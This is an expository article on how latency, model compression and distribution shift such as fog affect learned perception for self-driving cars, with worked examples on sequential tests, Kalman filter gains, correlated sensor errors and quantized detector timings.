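# Speed, accuracy and robustness of learned perception under distribution shift

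## Speed, accuracy and distribution shift in learned perception

Learned perception is software trained on data to turn readings from cameras, lidar, radar or other sensors into descriptions of the world, such as where a lane edge or a pedestrian is. Cars and robots depend on it, and because they act in scenes that keep changing, their designers care about its speed as well as its accuracy. Latency is the time between a sensor reading and the output computed from it.

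Designers must also account for distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, list changes in lighting, changes in sensor hardware and the move from synthetic to real images among its common causes. Many methods reduce latency by removing something, such as parts of the network or some of the frames. The loss may matter little on familiar data but a good deal in unfamiliar conditions, such as a foggy night.

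### One frame, from sensor to action

A car's camera captures an image and sends it to a computer, which decodes it and crops or resizes it. A neural network then computes an output, such as boxes around vehicles with a confidence score for each. Other code removes duplicate boxes and matches the rest to objects from earlier frames. The planner uses these results to choose a path, and a controller turns the wheel. Some recent driving models combine perception and planning in one network that takes an image and outputs a path.

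Running the neural network often takes only a small part of a system's response time. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median of 59.5 ms from image capture to motor signal, measured over 528 frames on a miniature car. The network's computation (inference) took 2.5 ms of that, and the link from camera to computer took about 27 ms.

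Steps other than inference also add delay on a full-scale vehicle running a far larger model, though their share of the total differs. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, ran a merged driving model called DriveVA and measured a median of 1.50 s from camera read to finished plan, of which inference took 1.03 s. Most of the remaining time went to reprojecting, encoding and decoding frames, preprocessing, and publishing the result to the rest of the car. The car also follows each plan until the next one arrives, so the image behind the plan in use was typically 2.26 s old. Laboratory timings were a poor guide to onboard speed, since onboard inference time differed from laboratory time by more than 10% for three of five models, even with the same processor model, weights and inputs.

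Combining sensors adds further delay. Cameras commonly deliver 30 to 60 readings a second, lidar 10 to 20 and radar 10 to 30, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), and software has to buffer and align them before it can combine them. At ten readings a second, the newest lidar scan can be 100 ms old before any computation starts. The survey therefore recommends latency figures that include preprocessing, synchronization and post-processing, not just the network's runtime. *PLM-Net* (2024), a method for compensating for delay in steering, uses a single value for the whole delay from perception to actuation, which a real vehicle could estimate by comparing synchronized timestamps along the way.

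Running time also varies. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested eleven algorithms from across a driving pipeline on the same input and found that running time varied far more for perception than for localization or planning. A time budget based on the average will therefore be too short for the slow frames.

What latency costs depends on speed. At 20 m/s, which is 72 km/h, a car covers 1 m in 50 ms and 4 m in 200 ms, all of it before the output exists. DriveVA's 1.50 s would come to 30 m, although Huang and colleagues never drove it that fast; they capped the car at 4 m/s, where the same delay is 6 m. An output can thus be right about the frame and wrong about the road. (Streaming accuracy, which scores an output against the world as it is when the output is ready, builds this into the measurement.)

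Each stage can also introduce errors. Glare or dirt on the lens removes information that no later stage can recover. A tight crop can cut off the street a car is about to turn into. The network can miss something that is there (a false negative) or report something that is not (a false positive). The delay adds error even when every earlier stage worked.

### How designers buy speed

The most direct way to make perception faster is to use a smaller model. A designer can choose a compact network from the start or compress a large one by pruning or quantization. Pruning removes weights or larger parts of the network, and quantization stores or computes its numbers with fewer bits.

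Another method is to spend less computation on some inputs than on others. A network with early exit produces its output from an intermediate layer when its confidence passes a threshold. *AutoCast* (2021) describes a simpler case, a system in which vehicles share lidar data. Planning a new path took 24 ms on average, but the system could often keep the previous path after a check of about 10 ms. The whole pipeline took around 80 ms per scan, fast enough to keep up with ten scans a second. A system that varies its computation can still be slow. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes a driving model whose depth of reasoning depends on the scene, and its median latency was 3.42 s on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. A car moving at 20 m/s travels about 68 m in that time.

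The last method is to give the network less input, by skipping frames or making them coarser. How much skipping frames hurts driving depends on what the vehicle does between perception results. *Beyond Planning* (2026) ran closed-loop tests, in which the system's outputs change what it senses next. At five perception results a second, driving collapsed if the car held its last command until the next result. When a lightweight module, taking less than 0.5 ms, recomputed the command between results, the driving score hardly depended on the perception rate.

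Huang and colleagues compared two ways of discarding the same number of pixels. Cropping the edges moved the models' planned paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as lowering the resolution did. In six of the seven configurations, planned paths moved less when the image was reduced to a ninth of its pixels than when cropping removed only 19% of them. This favours lowering the resolution over cropping. But the comparison used recorded frames and measured changes in the plans, not collisions, and plans may have changed little at low resolution because no small, distant object mattered in those frames.

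### What is being traded

Speed, familiar accuracy and shifted accuracy are easy to confuse. Speed depends on the model, the hardware and the surrounding pipeline. Familiar accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, and most headline scores measure this. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a stated way, so a model has a separate shifted accuracy for each kind of shift, such as fog or a new city.

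Trading speed against familiar accuracy is ordinary engineering. On a benchmark of recorded driving with a composite score from 0 to 100, Huang and colleagues measured 84.1 for a camera-only model that needs 69 ms of inference, 90.3 for one that needs 485 ms and 91.2 for DriveVA at 947 ms. Another model took over four seconds and scored 89.8, so slowness guarantees nothing. The best accuracy reachable at each latency traces out a speed-accuracy curve, and a designer picks a point on it. (The score here grades driving, not perception alone, but the shape of the bargain is the same.)

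It is harder to determine whether the trade-off between speed and accuracy stays the same under distribution shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow detector finds 95% of pedestrians in familiar conditions and a fast one finds 93%, a gap of two percentage points. If fog lowers these rates to 80% and 78%, the gap is unchanged, and anyone who accepted it in good weather can still accept it. If fog lowers them to 80% and 65%, the gap grows to fifteen points, and accepting the smaller gap did not mean accepting this one. Test data from familiar conditions cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers use the term "effective robustness" for the amount by which a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data would predict.

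Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and they accept the odd consequence that a model performing badly everywhere counts as robust. For a vehicle, this definition is useful only if accuracy under distribution shift is reported with it.

### Kinds of shift, and how far they go

The best-known tests of distribution shift use corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This gives 75 corrupted versions of each image. The corruptions are types of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. A companion set, CIFAR-10-C, uses the small images of the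 ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Networks are not supposed to train on the corruptions before they are tested.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on each corruption by adding up its error rates over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet gets 100. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that it measures only the increase in error caused by corruption.

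In the 2019 results, SqueezeNet, a network designed to be compact, beat AlexNet on clean images, with an error of 41.8% against 43.5%. It did worse than AlexNet on corrupted images, scoring 104.4 (higher is worse). SqueezeNet was slightly better in fog but far worse on JPEG compression, where it scored 134. One comparison of two old networks doesn't prove a rule about small models, but it shows that the ranking on clean images can reverse under corruption.

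Other shifts change the scene instead of degrading the picture. A superseded first version of the same work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), tested familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. Driving models face a similar shift in new places. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a driving network on real street footage, one trained in a simulator and the other on real data. The simulator-trained version reacted 1.5 to 4.9 times as strongly to darkened and compressed frames, but a second pair of models showed a ratio of only 1.13, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain. They also ran several models in six simulated combinations of town and weather. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of environments, some of the models ranked differently in one environment than in the other.

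Objects can also appear in new poses, and the simplest test of this uses rotated digits. Sensors can fail too. In simulation, Huang and colleagues blacked out a random rectangle on every camera. The share of routes with a collision rose by 30 percentage points for models that use only forward views but held steady for models with six cameras. All the models failed under a more severe blackout.

Accuracy at a single level of shift doesn't show how quickly performance falls as the shift grows. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, measured this with NoisyMNIST, handwritten digits with ten increasing levels of random noise. They trained their models on the clean digits and the first noise level, then tested them on the clean digits and every noise level. The table gives average accuracy for standard training, with the best models selected in two ways.

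| Noise step | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models picked on clean digits | 99.4% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 82.7% | 48.4% | 22.0% |
| Models picked on step 2 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 90.5% | 64.9% | 33.8% |

The model's accuracy is about 98% at step 2 but below 40% at step 5, where guessing would give 10%, so someone who stopped testing at step 2 would call it robust. The rows differ by only half a point in accuracy on clean digits, but at step 5 the models that were worse on clean digits are ahead by about twelve points, though individual models vary too much for the exact gap to be reliable. On these grounds, Li and colleagues criticize benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, that report one sum over all severities.

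With standard training, the sharp drop in accuracy came at a larger shift for the bigger network. At step 6, accuracy had fallen to 26.5% for a small network with 0.37 million parameters and to 54.8% for ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. But Li and colleagues also report results for eight training methods meant to improve robustness, and under five of them the small network was more accurate at that step, though in one case by less than half a percentage point. Training on severe shifts also does not reliably make a network robust to mild ones. With rotated digits, adding strongly rotated examples to the training data could lower accuracy on slightly rotated ones.

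One response to distribution shift is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model on unlabelled data while it is in use. This may recover some of the lost accuracy, but the extra computation can reduce the time saved by using a faster model.

### When tolerated errors become failures

Every perception system makes errors, so designers build in error tolerance, which is a rule or margin that lets a system work despite perception errors of an expected rate, size and pattern. For example, a tracker, the software that follows an object from frame to frame, may run at ten frames a second. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker keeps the pedestrian at the predicted position. The detector then finds the pedestrian there in the next frame, and the miss has no consequence.

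Suppose the tracker drops an object after three misses in a row, and fog hides the pedestrian for ten frames. The planner's input then shows an empty road for most of a second, in which a car at 20 m/s covers well over 10 m. This is a robustness failure, meaning harmful errors that appear after a shift because the system's error tolerance no longer absorbs them. Ten misses scattered over a hundred frames would have produced the same detection rate but no harm. The fog was harmful because it caused misses in consecutive frames. Errors that share a cause in this way are called common-cause errors, and an average accuracy figure does not reveal them.

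Latency reduces tolerance in much the same way. Huang and colleagues added delays to the plans of a driving model that had completed all five of its trips on a 143 m route. It still completed every trip with an extra 0.5 s or 1.0 s, but with an extra 2.0 s the safety driver had to take over in both trips. The 95th-percentile rate at which the wheel turned rose from 25 degrees a second with no added delay to 40 at 1.0 s and 80 at 2.0 s. The increase at 1.0 s was some warning of the later failures, and a count of completed trips would have missed it. The trips were few and slow, so the limit of one to two seconds is specific to that car on that route.

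The same model also left its lane on both trips when the experimenters blacked out its two side cameras. On a recorded, human-driven trip with the same cameras blacked out, the median distance between its plans and the driven path had been less than a metre.

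## Theory: stopping rules, sensor models and redundant detections

A tracker that drops a pedestrian's track after three missed detections combines unreliable evidence from several frames into one decision. Statisticians worked out in the 1940s how many observations such a decision needs. Their result holds as long as the detector's error rates match the designer's estimates, but distribution shift changes those rates. Because the theory's assumptions are explicit, an analyst can deliberately violate one and calculate how much worse the decisions become.

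### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test chooses between two hypotheses, such as an obstacle ahead and an empty road. For each observation, the test computes how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than the other. It adds up the logarithms of these ratios and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. Easy cases need fewer observations than hard ones. Alan Turing independently developed an equivalent method in the same decade (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020, *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*).

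In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the test uses the true probability ratios. The true ratios are indispensable, but independence matters less. According to Ebihara and colleagues, Wald needed it only to guarantee that the test ends and to make the ratios easy to calculate, and the limits on the error rates hold without it.

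If a detector fires in 80% of frames with an obstacle and 20% of frames without one, a firing is four times as probable with an obstacle as without, and a silent frame is four times as probable on an empty road. Every frame therefore moves the total up or down by the same amount, so the test amounts to counting firings and silent frames. If the system decides as soon as one count leads the other by four, and obstacles and empty roads are equally common, the odds in favor of its decision are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1.

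Let p be the chance that the detector fires when an obstacle is present, k the lead that ends the test, and r = p/(1 − p). Swapping firings and silences in any run of frames that ends in a miss gives a run that ends in a correct detection. The swapped run has k more firings and k fewer silences, so it is r^k times as probable, and the miss rate is therefore 1/(1 + r^k). Each frame adds 2p − 1 on average to the lead of firings over silences, so the expected running time is the average final lead divided by 2p − 1, which equals k/(2p − 1) × (r^k − 1)/(r^k + 1) frames.

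| Firing rate with an obstacle present | Obstacles missed | Average frames to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (as designed) | 0.4% | 6.6 |
| 70% | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 55% | 31% | 15.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 16.0 |
| 30% | 97% | 9.3 |
| 20% | 99.6% | 6.6 |

A shift that lowers the firing rate from 80% to 55% makes the system slow and unreliable. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 20 m/s travels about 30 m before the average decision, up from 13 m, and misses rise about eightyfold. With a more severe shift, to 30%, the system is almost always wrong and decides faster than it does at 55%.

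The average decision time is the same in the rows for 70% and 30%, and so is the full distribution of decision times. A monitor that measured only decision times therefore could not tell a slightly weakened detector from a nearly useless one. By the mirror-image argument, wrong decisions also take exactly as long as right ones at any given firing rate, so a quick answer from this test is no more likely to be right than a slow one.

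The detector still carries information after the shift, since even at 30% it fires more often with an obstacle than without. A test that used the new ratios could bring misses back to 0.4%. By Wald's approximation it would need about 18 frames at a firing rate of 55% and about 195 at 30%, or nearly 20 seconds at ten frames a second. A system that updates its ratios pays for the shift in time, and one that keeps the old ratios pays in misses. (Early exit applies a similar stopping threshold inside a single network, with layers in place of frames.)

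### Neural networks as the source of evidence

Nobody can write down the probability of a camera image given a pedestrian, so a practical version of the test has to learn its likelihood ratios. SPRT-TANDEM, the method of Ebihara and colleagues, uses two networks to do this. The first turns each frame into a short list of features, and the second takes the features of the current frame and up to N earlier ones and outputs a probability for each of two classes. The method adds up the log odds from windows of N + 1 frames and subtracts the log odds from the overlaps between them, so that evidence shared by neighbouring frames counts only once. Setting N to zero treats the frames as independent.

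One test was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones in 20-frame videos where the digit gradually emerges from noise. With N = 10, SPRT-TANDEM reached 93.8% accuracy after two frames on average and 99.5% after ten. The best competing method that could also stop early reached 89.0% after two frames, and a network that always used ten frames reached 97.0%. Treating the frames as independent lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points at two frames and by almost nothing at ten.

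On real videos, the benefit of more frames depended on how much information a single frame contained. For two handstand exercises that look alike in a still image, accuracy rose from 94.4% at two frames to 96.2% at ten, though the test set held only 105 videos. For telling live faces from fakes, accuracy was already 99.8% after 1.2 frames, so more frames could add little. A designer can adjust the trade-off between speed and accuracy by changing the thresholds, without retraining.

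These results all measure accuracy on familiar data, and the comparison counted frames, which left out the networks' running time. A successor, *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (2021), extended the method from two classes to many. On four public datasets, the extended method was more accurate than the methods it was compared with and used fewer observations. Wald's guarantee still depends on correct likelihood ratios, and a network that learned to estimate them in clear weather has no way to make them correct in fog.

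The test in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) requires less from the network, because it uses only the label the network gives each observation and ignores the probabilities. It works like a bet against the default hypothesis, here that the road is empty. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes part of it on the label that has come up most often so far, against the label "empty road". The alarm goes off when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α, or 100 units for α = 1%.

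On an empty road, the chance that wealth ever gets that high is at most α. With an obstacle ahead, the alarm is certain to sound eventually, and the expected wait grows no faster than log(1/(αΔ))/Δ², where Δ is the frequency of the correct label minus that of "empty road". Hsu and Shekhar show that these guarantees still hold under a mismatch between training and use, as long as the correct label is still the most frequent.

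For the detector in the worked case, Δ is 0.6 at a firing rate of 80% and 0.1 at 55%, so 1/Δ² is 36 times as large at 55%. At 30% the condition fails, because "empty road" is the most frequent label even with an obstacle in front of the car. The bettor then does no better than on an empty road, and with probability at least 1 − α the alarm never sounds.

A system could also test for the shift itself. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) describes a test that averages a score based on a model's errors and classifies the data as safe once the average falls below a boundary. The designer sets a target shift, and the boundary is that target minus an allowance for chance that shrinks as data accumulate. If the true shift is at least as large as the target, the probability that the test wrongly classifies the data as safe is at most β, which the designer also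 chooses.

The theorem provides no such protection against smaller shifts, so the designer has to know beforehand how much shift the rest of the system can tolerate, which may be very little. In the worked example, misses increase eightfold when the firing rate falls from 80% to 70%.

### Accurate filters and changed noise

Vehicles also need perception to estimate quantities, such as the car's position in its lane. The best-known theoretical result on this comes from *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019), which studies a system whose state, for example position and velocity, follows linear equations with random disturbances. A camera and a learned network supply noisy measurements of part of that state. A filter predicts the next state, compares the prediction with the new measurement and moves its estimate some of the way towards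 the measurement. The gain, K, sets how far it moves.

The Kalman filter uses the gain that minimizes mean squared error for a given noise level. Here the designer estimates that level from training data, so the gain is optimal only while the camera and network stay as noisy as they were in training.

Al Makdah and colleagues evaluate each filter gain by the filter's long-run mean squared error under the learned noise and by its sensitivity, the rate at which that error grows as the measurement noise grows. They prove that the lowest sensitivity achievable with an error of at most δ falls strictly as δ rises from the Kalman filter's error to the error of a filter that ignores the camera. Among the filters that achieve this minimum, any improvement in accuracy under the learned noise reduces robustness, and the Kalman filter is both the most accurate and the most sensitive.

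The simplest special case shows why. Let the prediction have an error variance of 1 and the measurement a noise variance of R. The mean squared error of the combined estimate is then (1 − K)² + K²R. Suppose the training data gave R = 0.1, and rain raises it to 2.5.

| Gain K | Error at the learned noise, R = 0.1 | Error at R = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (Kalman filter) | 0.09 | 2.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
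| 0 (camera ignored) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Kalman filter, which was best in training, does worse in the rain than having no camera, because it follows nearly every wrong measurement. The more cautious filter outperforms it only when the noise variance exceeds about 0.42, roughly four times the learned value.

Al Makdah and colleagues applied the same change in noise variance, from 0.1 to 2.5, to a simulated vehicle that had to follow a path. A more cautious filter kept the vehicle closer to the path than the Kalman filter after the change, although the Kalman filter did better under the learned noise. The theorem covers only systems whose state decays without control input. A rolling car's position does not, so the vehicle result is numerical evidence. The researchers found a similar trade-off when they chose the steering controller and filter together.

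They also took perception errors from CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear and rainy weather. These errors do not follow the bell curve that the proof assumes. Of six filters, the most accurate in clear weather lost the most accuracy in rain, relative to its clear-weather error. That measure favours the conclusion, though, because the most accurate filter's loss is divided by the smallest error.

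The model also assumes that the filter is linear, that its gain never changes, and that only the amount of noise shifts. A filter that re-estimated the noise while driving could lower its gain in the rain and avoid part of the trade-off. The model does not cover missing measurements, such as when a pedestrian disappears in fog. The theorem also does not imply that inaccurate filters are robust in general. In the special case above, a gain of 1.2 gives errors of 0.18 and 3.64, both higher than the Kalman filter's.

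The theorem concerns the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, not speed. Its model does not include latency, and every filter in it takes the same amount of computation. Making a network smaller and faster does not lower the gain of the filter behind it. A smaller network is likely to deliver noisier measurements, which raises the error of every filter that uses them. The result therefore does not show that fast perception is robust or that it is fragile.

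### Repeated detections

A tracker can also use a fixed window, for example by confirming an object once the detector has found it in three of five frames. If the detector misses the object in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the tracker fails to confirm only 0.9% of objects.

Repeated detection does not help when the misses fall on the same objects every time. Suppose the detector finds nine objects out of ten in every frame and never finds the tenth, perhaps because it is a person in dark clothing against a dark wall. Its hit rate per frame is still 90%, but now 10% of objects stay unconfirmed. If half of the misses are persistent like this and the other half are scattered across frames, 5.1% stay unconfirmed, and almost all of these are objects the detector never finds.

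Distribution shift can also lower the hit rate. If misses are independent and the hit rate is 60%, the rule leaves 32% of objects unconfirmed. The detector's miss rate is then four times what it was before, and the tracker misses 37 times as many objects. Below a 50% hit rate, the window does worse than a single frame. At 40%, it leaves 68% of objects unconfirmed, while a single frame would miss 60%. Wald's test also does worse than a single frame below 50%, because counting votes amplifies whichever answer is more common.

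A looser rule that required only one detection in five frames would reduce misses, leaving only 1% of objects unconfirmed by a detector with a 60% hit rate. But if the detector also reported a phantom object in 5% of empty frames, again independently, the loose rule would confirm a phantom in 23% of windows, compared with about 0.1% under the strict rule. That is far too often for a car that brakes when an object is confirmed.

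Faster perception supplies more frames in the same time, but the frames are closer together and more alike. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) bases its estimates of test data on an assumption it calls ad hoc, that frames are probably highly correlated when the car has moved less than a metre between them and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At ten frames a second and 20 m/s, five frames span 8 m. If the assumption is roughly right, that is too short a distance to count on any two of them being independent. Five frames spaced ten metres apart would span 40 m, which takes two seconds at the same speed.

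### Redundant sensors and networks

A second sensor can remove the dependence between misses even before the car moves. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same obstacle in 1 case in a million.

Now suppose that one shared cause, such as thick fog, blinds both sensors for 1 obstacle in 10,000. Each sensor still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. Together they now miss about 101 obstacles in a million, a hundred times as many as if their misses were independent. Removing every miss that the fog does not cause would lower the figure only to 100, and adding a third sensor that the same fog blinds would not lower it further. Common-cause errors set a minimum joint miss rate, and only removing the cause, or adding a sensor that it does not affect, lowers that minimum.

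Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for two systems that each fail with the same small probability p. If ρ is the correlation between the systems' errors, they fail together with a probability of about ρp + p². The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for systems that always fail together, and in the fog example it is about 0.1. The probability of a joint failure is close to p², the value for independent errors, only when ρ is about as small as p.

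Their measurements are far from that. On the handwritten letters in EMNIST, the errors of two small networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.73 to 0.74. Training each network on a different half of the images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 and 0.66 respectively, while changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training on half the images also lowered accuracy, from 91.2% to 89.6% on letters. For the letters, the exact form of the formula, p² + ρp(1 − p), gives a joint error rate of about 6.5% for both kinds of pair, so separate training data did not make joint errors less frequent.

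Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation rounded to 1.0 for the eighth of the letters on which the networks were most certain, and was between 0.25 and 0.45 for the eighth on which they were least certain. A second network is therefore least likely to correct the same errors that a confidence score is least likely to reveal. Some of these apparent errors may be mislabeled images that both networks classified correctly.

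With five networks the 3-in-5 rule can be checked directly. At least three of the five were right on 92% of letters, when a single network was right on 91%. Five independent networks of that accuracy would have reached 99.4%. (The study prints 96% for the independent case, a value that its own formula does not reproduce.)

Mildly penalizing shared errors during training raised the combined accuracy of two networks by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

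Errors were less correlated when the networks received different views of the same object. In another experiment, each of five networks was given a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.24. Single networks classified between 70% and 82% of the digits correctly, and summing their outputs raised this to 89%. This suggests that varying the inputs reduces error correlation more than varying the networks does, but views of a toy digit are only weak evidence about a camera, a lidar and a radar, which rely on different physics.

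All of these experiments tested the networks on familiar data, without distribution shift. A shift that degrades both networks' input at once could well raise the correlations.

Starting from German road deaths in 2019, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of whether perception is safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent systems would cut this to about 52 million frames, because each could be tested against a much looser limit. A correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise the requirement to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to justify the smaller test takes about as many frames as the direct test, because both depend on observing the same rare joint failures.

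Designers still assume that errors are independent because this reduces computation. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026), a robot asks a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, whether each of several facts about a kitchen is true. Azran and Keren multiply the resulting probabilities as if the errors were independent, though they say the errors probably aren't in practice. Glare on a fridge door, for example, could make several answers wrong at once.

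*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible causes of sensor faults into five categories that apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Hardware faults arise inside the sensor, as when an ageing laser shortens a lidar's range. Environmental faults come from outside sources such as fog or dirt. Calibration faults are errors in a sensor's settings or in its assumed position on the car, and software faults occur in the sensor's built-in processing, before any perception network runs. Synergistic faults occur when several of these interact to produce an effect that they would not produce separately.

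The taxonomy helps identify which pairs of sensors share a weakness. Fog reduces a camera's contrast and a lidar's range but affects radar much less, so in fog either sensor is better paired with radar than with the other. Dirt can cover a camera lens, block a lidar's window and weaken a radar's signal, so one muddy road could degrade all three sensors even though they work on different physical principles.

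Possenti and colleagues argue that redundancy may fail when degradations are correlated across sensors or arise before the system combines their data. They do not measure how often this happens, but they provide a free toolkit to help measure it. Its 94 routines add faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. The toolkit can also place faults in bursts of consecutive frames, where a tracker's tolerance for isolated misses does not help.

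### Rate, dependence and time

An error-tolerance rule must therefore meet conditions on the error rate, the dependence between errors and the time to a decision. If the rule counts votes, the detector must be right in clearly more than half of the frames. A run of misses must not last longer than the window, and the sensors must not all miss at the same time. The rule must also produce a decision before the car has to act. Fog can break all of these conditions at once, because it lowers the hit rate, causes misses in consecutive frames and shortens the distance at which anything is visible.

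A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33 m to stop if it brakes firmly, at 6 m/s². If its detector can first pick out a pedestrian at 60 m, the car has 27 m, or 1.3 seconds, before it must brake. Subtracting 0.2 seconds of latency leaves time for eleven frames at ten frames per second. Any deliberate delay, such as the one second for which Uber's test cars held back emergency braking in 2018, reduces that time.

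Within eleven independent frames, the sequential test with a lead of four confirms the pedestrian in 90% of cases when the hit rate is 80%, and in 33% when it is 55%. The much higher detection rates in the earlier table assume unlimited time. If fog cut the visible range to 45 m, only three frames would remain. The test needs at least four, so it could not confirm any pedestrian in time, even with a perfect detector.

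A detector that processes more frames per second can therefore tolerate a lower hit rate. With the same latency but 20 frames a second, a detector would have 22 frames and could confirm 90% of pedestrians in time with a hit rate of only 68%. In familiar conditions, it would be a fair substitute for the slower detector with an 80% hit rate.

Suppose a shift now lowers each detector's per-frame accuracy by 25 percentage points. The slow detector falls to 55% and confirms 33% of pedestrians in time. The fast one falls to 43% and confirms only 20%, although the two invented detectors matched each other before the shift. The fast detector does worse because it started closer to the point below which extra votes make the right answer less likely. The calculation also favours the fast detector by treating all 22 frames as independent, when the car moves only a metre between frames.

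## Image tests of smaller, pruned and quantized models

In the last worked example, a fast detector and a slow one each lost 25 percentage points of per-frame accuracy when conditions changed. Real networks may lose different amounts. To measure this, researchers test networks of several sizes and number formats on one fixed set of images, first clean and then altered. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they separate the network's errors from those of the tracker and the planner. Quantized robot policies must still be tested in closed loop. The image tests also don't account for processing time, because the image doesn't change while the network runs. Speed must therefore be measured separately, but some compression studies report only how much smaller the network became.

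### How pruning and quantization save time

A trained network consists mostly of weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. Pruning sets some of them to zero. A common method is to remove the weights closest to zero and then train the rest a little longer to recover accuracy, often in several rounds. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole channels or layers.

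Structured pruning leaves a smaller network, which runs faster on almost any processor. Unstructured pruning may save no time, because ordinary matrix routines take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Skipping the zeros requires special software or hardware, such as Nvidia processors that can skip two weights in every group of four. Storage savings can also fall short of the theoretical figure. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, pruned half the weights of three image classifiers, and the models shrank by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. They did not measure running time.

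Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to the nearest level on a grid. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 levels about 0.008 apart, and 4 bits allow 16 levels about 0.13 apart. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.302 at 8 bits and 0.33 at 4 bits. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during extra training so the weights can adjust to it.

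Rounding only the weights saves memory, but the processor usually converts them back to floating point before multiplying. To use faster integer arithmetic, a designer must also quantize the activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next. Their range depends on the image. Static quantization sets the range in advance from a sample of images, while dynamic quantization calculates it for each input, which takes time.

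Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, timed five sizes of YOLO12, a real-time object detector, on an Nvidia RTX 2070 graphics card. The table gives the times in milliseconds per image.

| Detector size | 32-bit | 16-bit | Static 8-bit | Dynamic 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Small | 8.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12.1 |
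| Medium | 20.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 25.5 |
| Large | 30.3 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 36.9 |
| Extra-large | 61.3 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 67.5 |

Reducing precision from 32 to 16 bits made the detectors 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast. In Karimov and colleagues' timings, the 16-bit version was faster than the 8-bit versions at every model size, although they describe static 8-bit as the fastest format. The dynamic 8-bit version was slower than even the 32-bit one, but it ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference.

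The 8-bit detectors were also less accurate, so their only advantage on this card was lower memory use. Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's accuracy from 0 to 100 and is higher when boxes are well placed and false positives are few. Static 8-bit quantization lowered mAP by 7.2 points for the smallest detector and 3.1 for the largest, while 16-bit arithmetic lowered it by less than a tenth of a point.

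Results could differ on another processor. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) recommends timing a detector on the hardware that will run it, because a version that Nvidia's TensorRT software has optimized for one device will not work correctly on another.

### Lower accuracy or a special weakness

A compressed network that does worse in fog than the original may have a particular problem with fog, or it may be slightly worse on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on familiar data to 75% on shifted data, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5.

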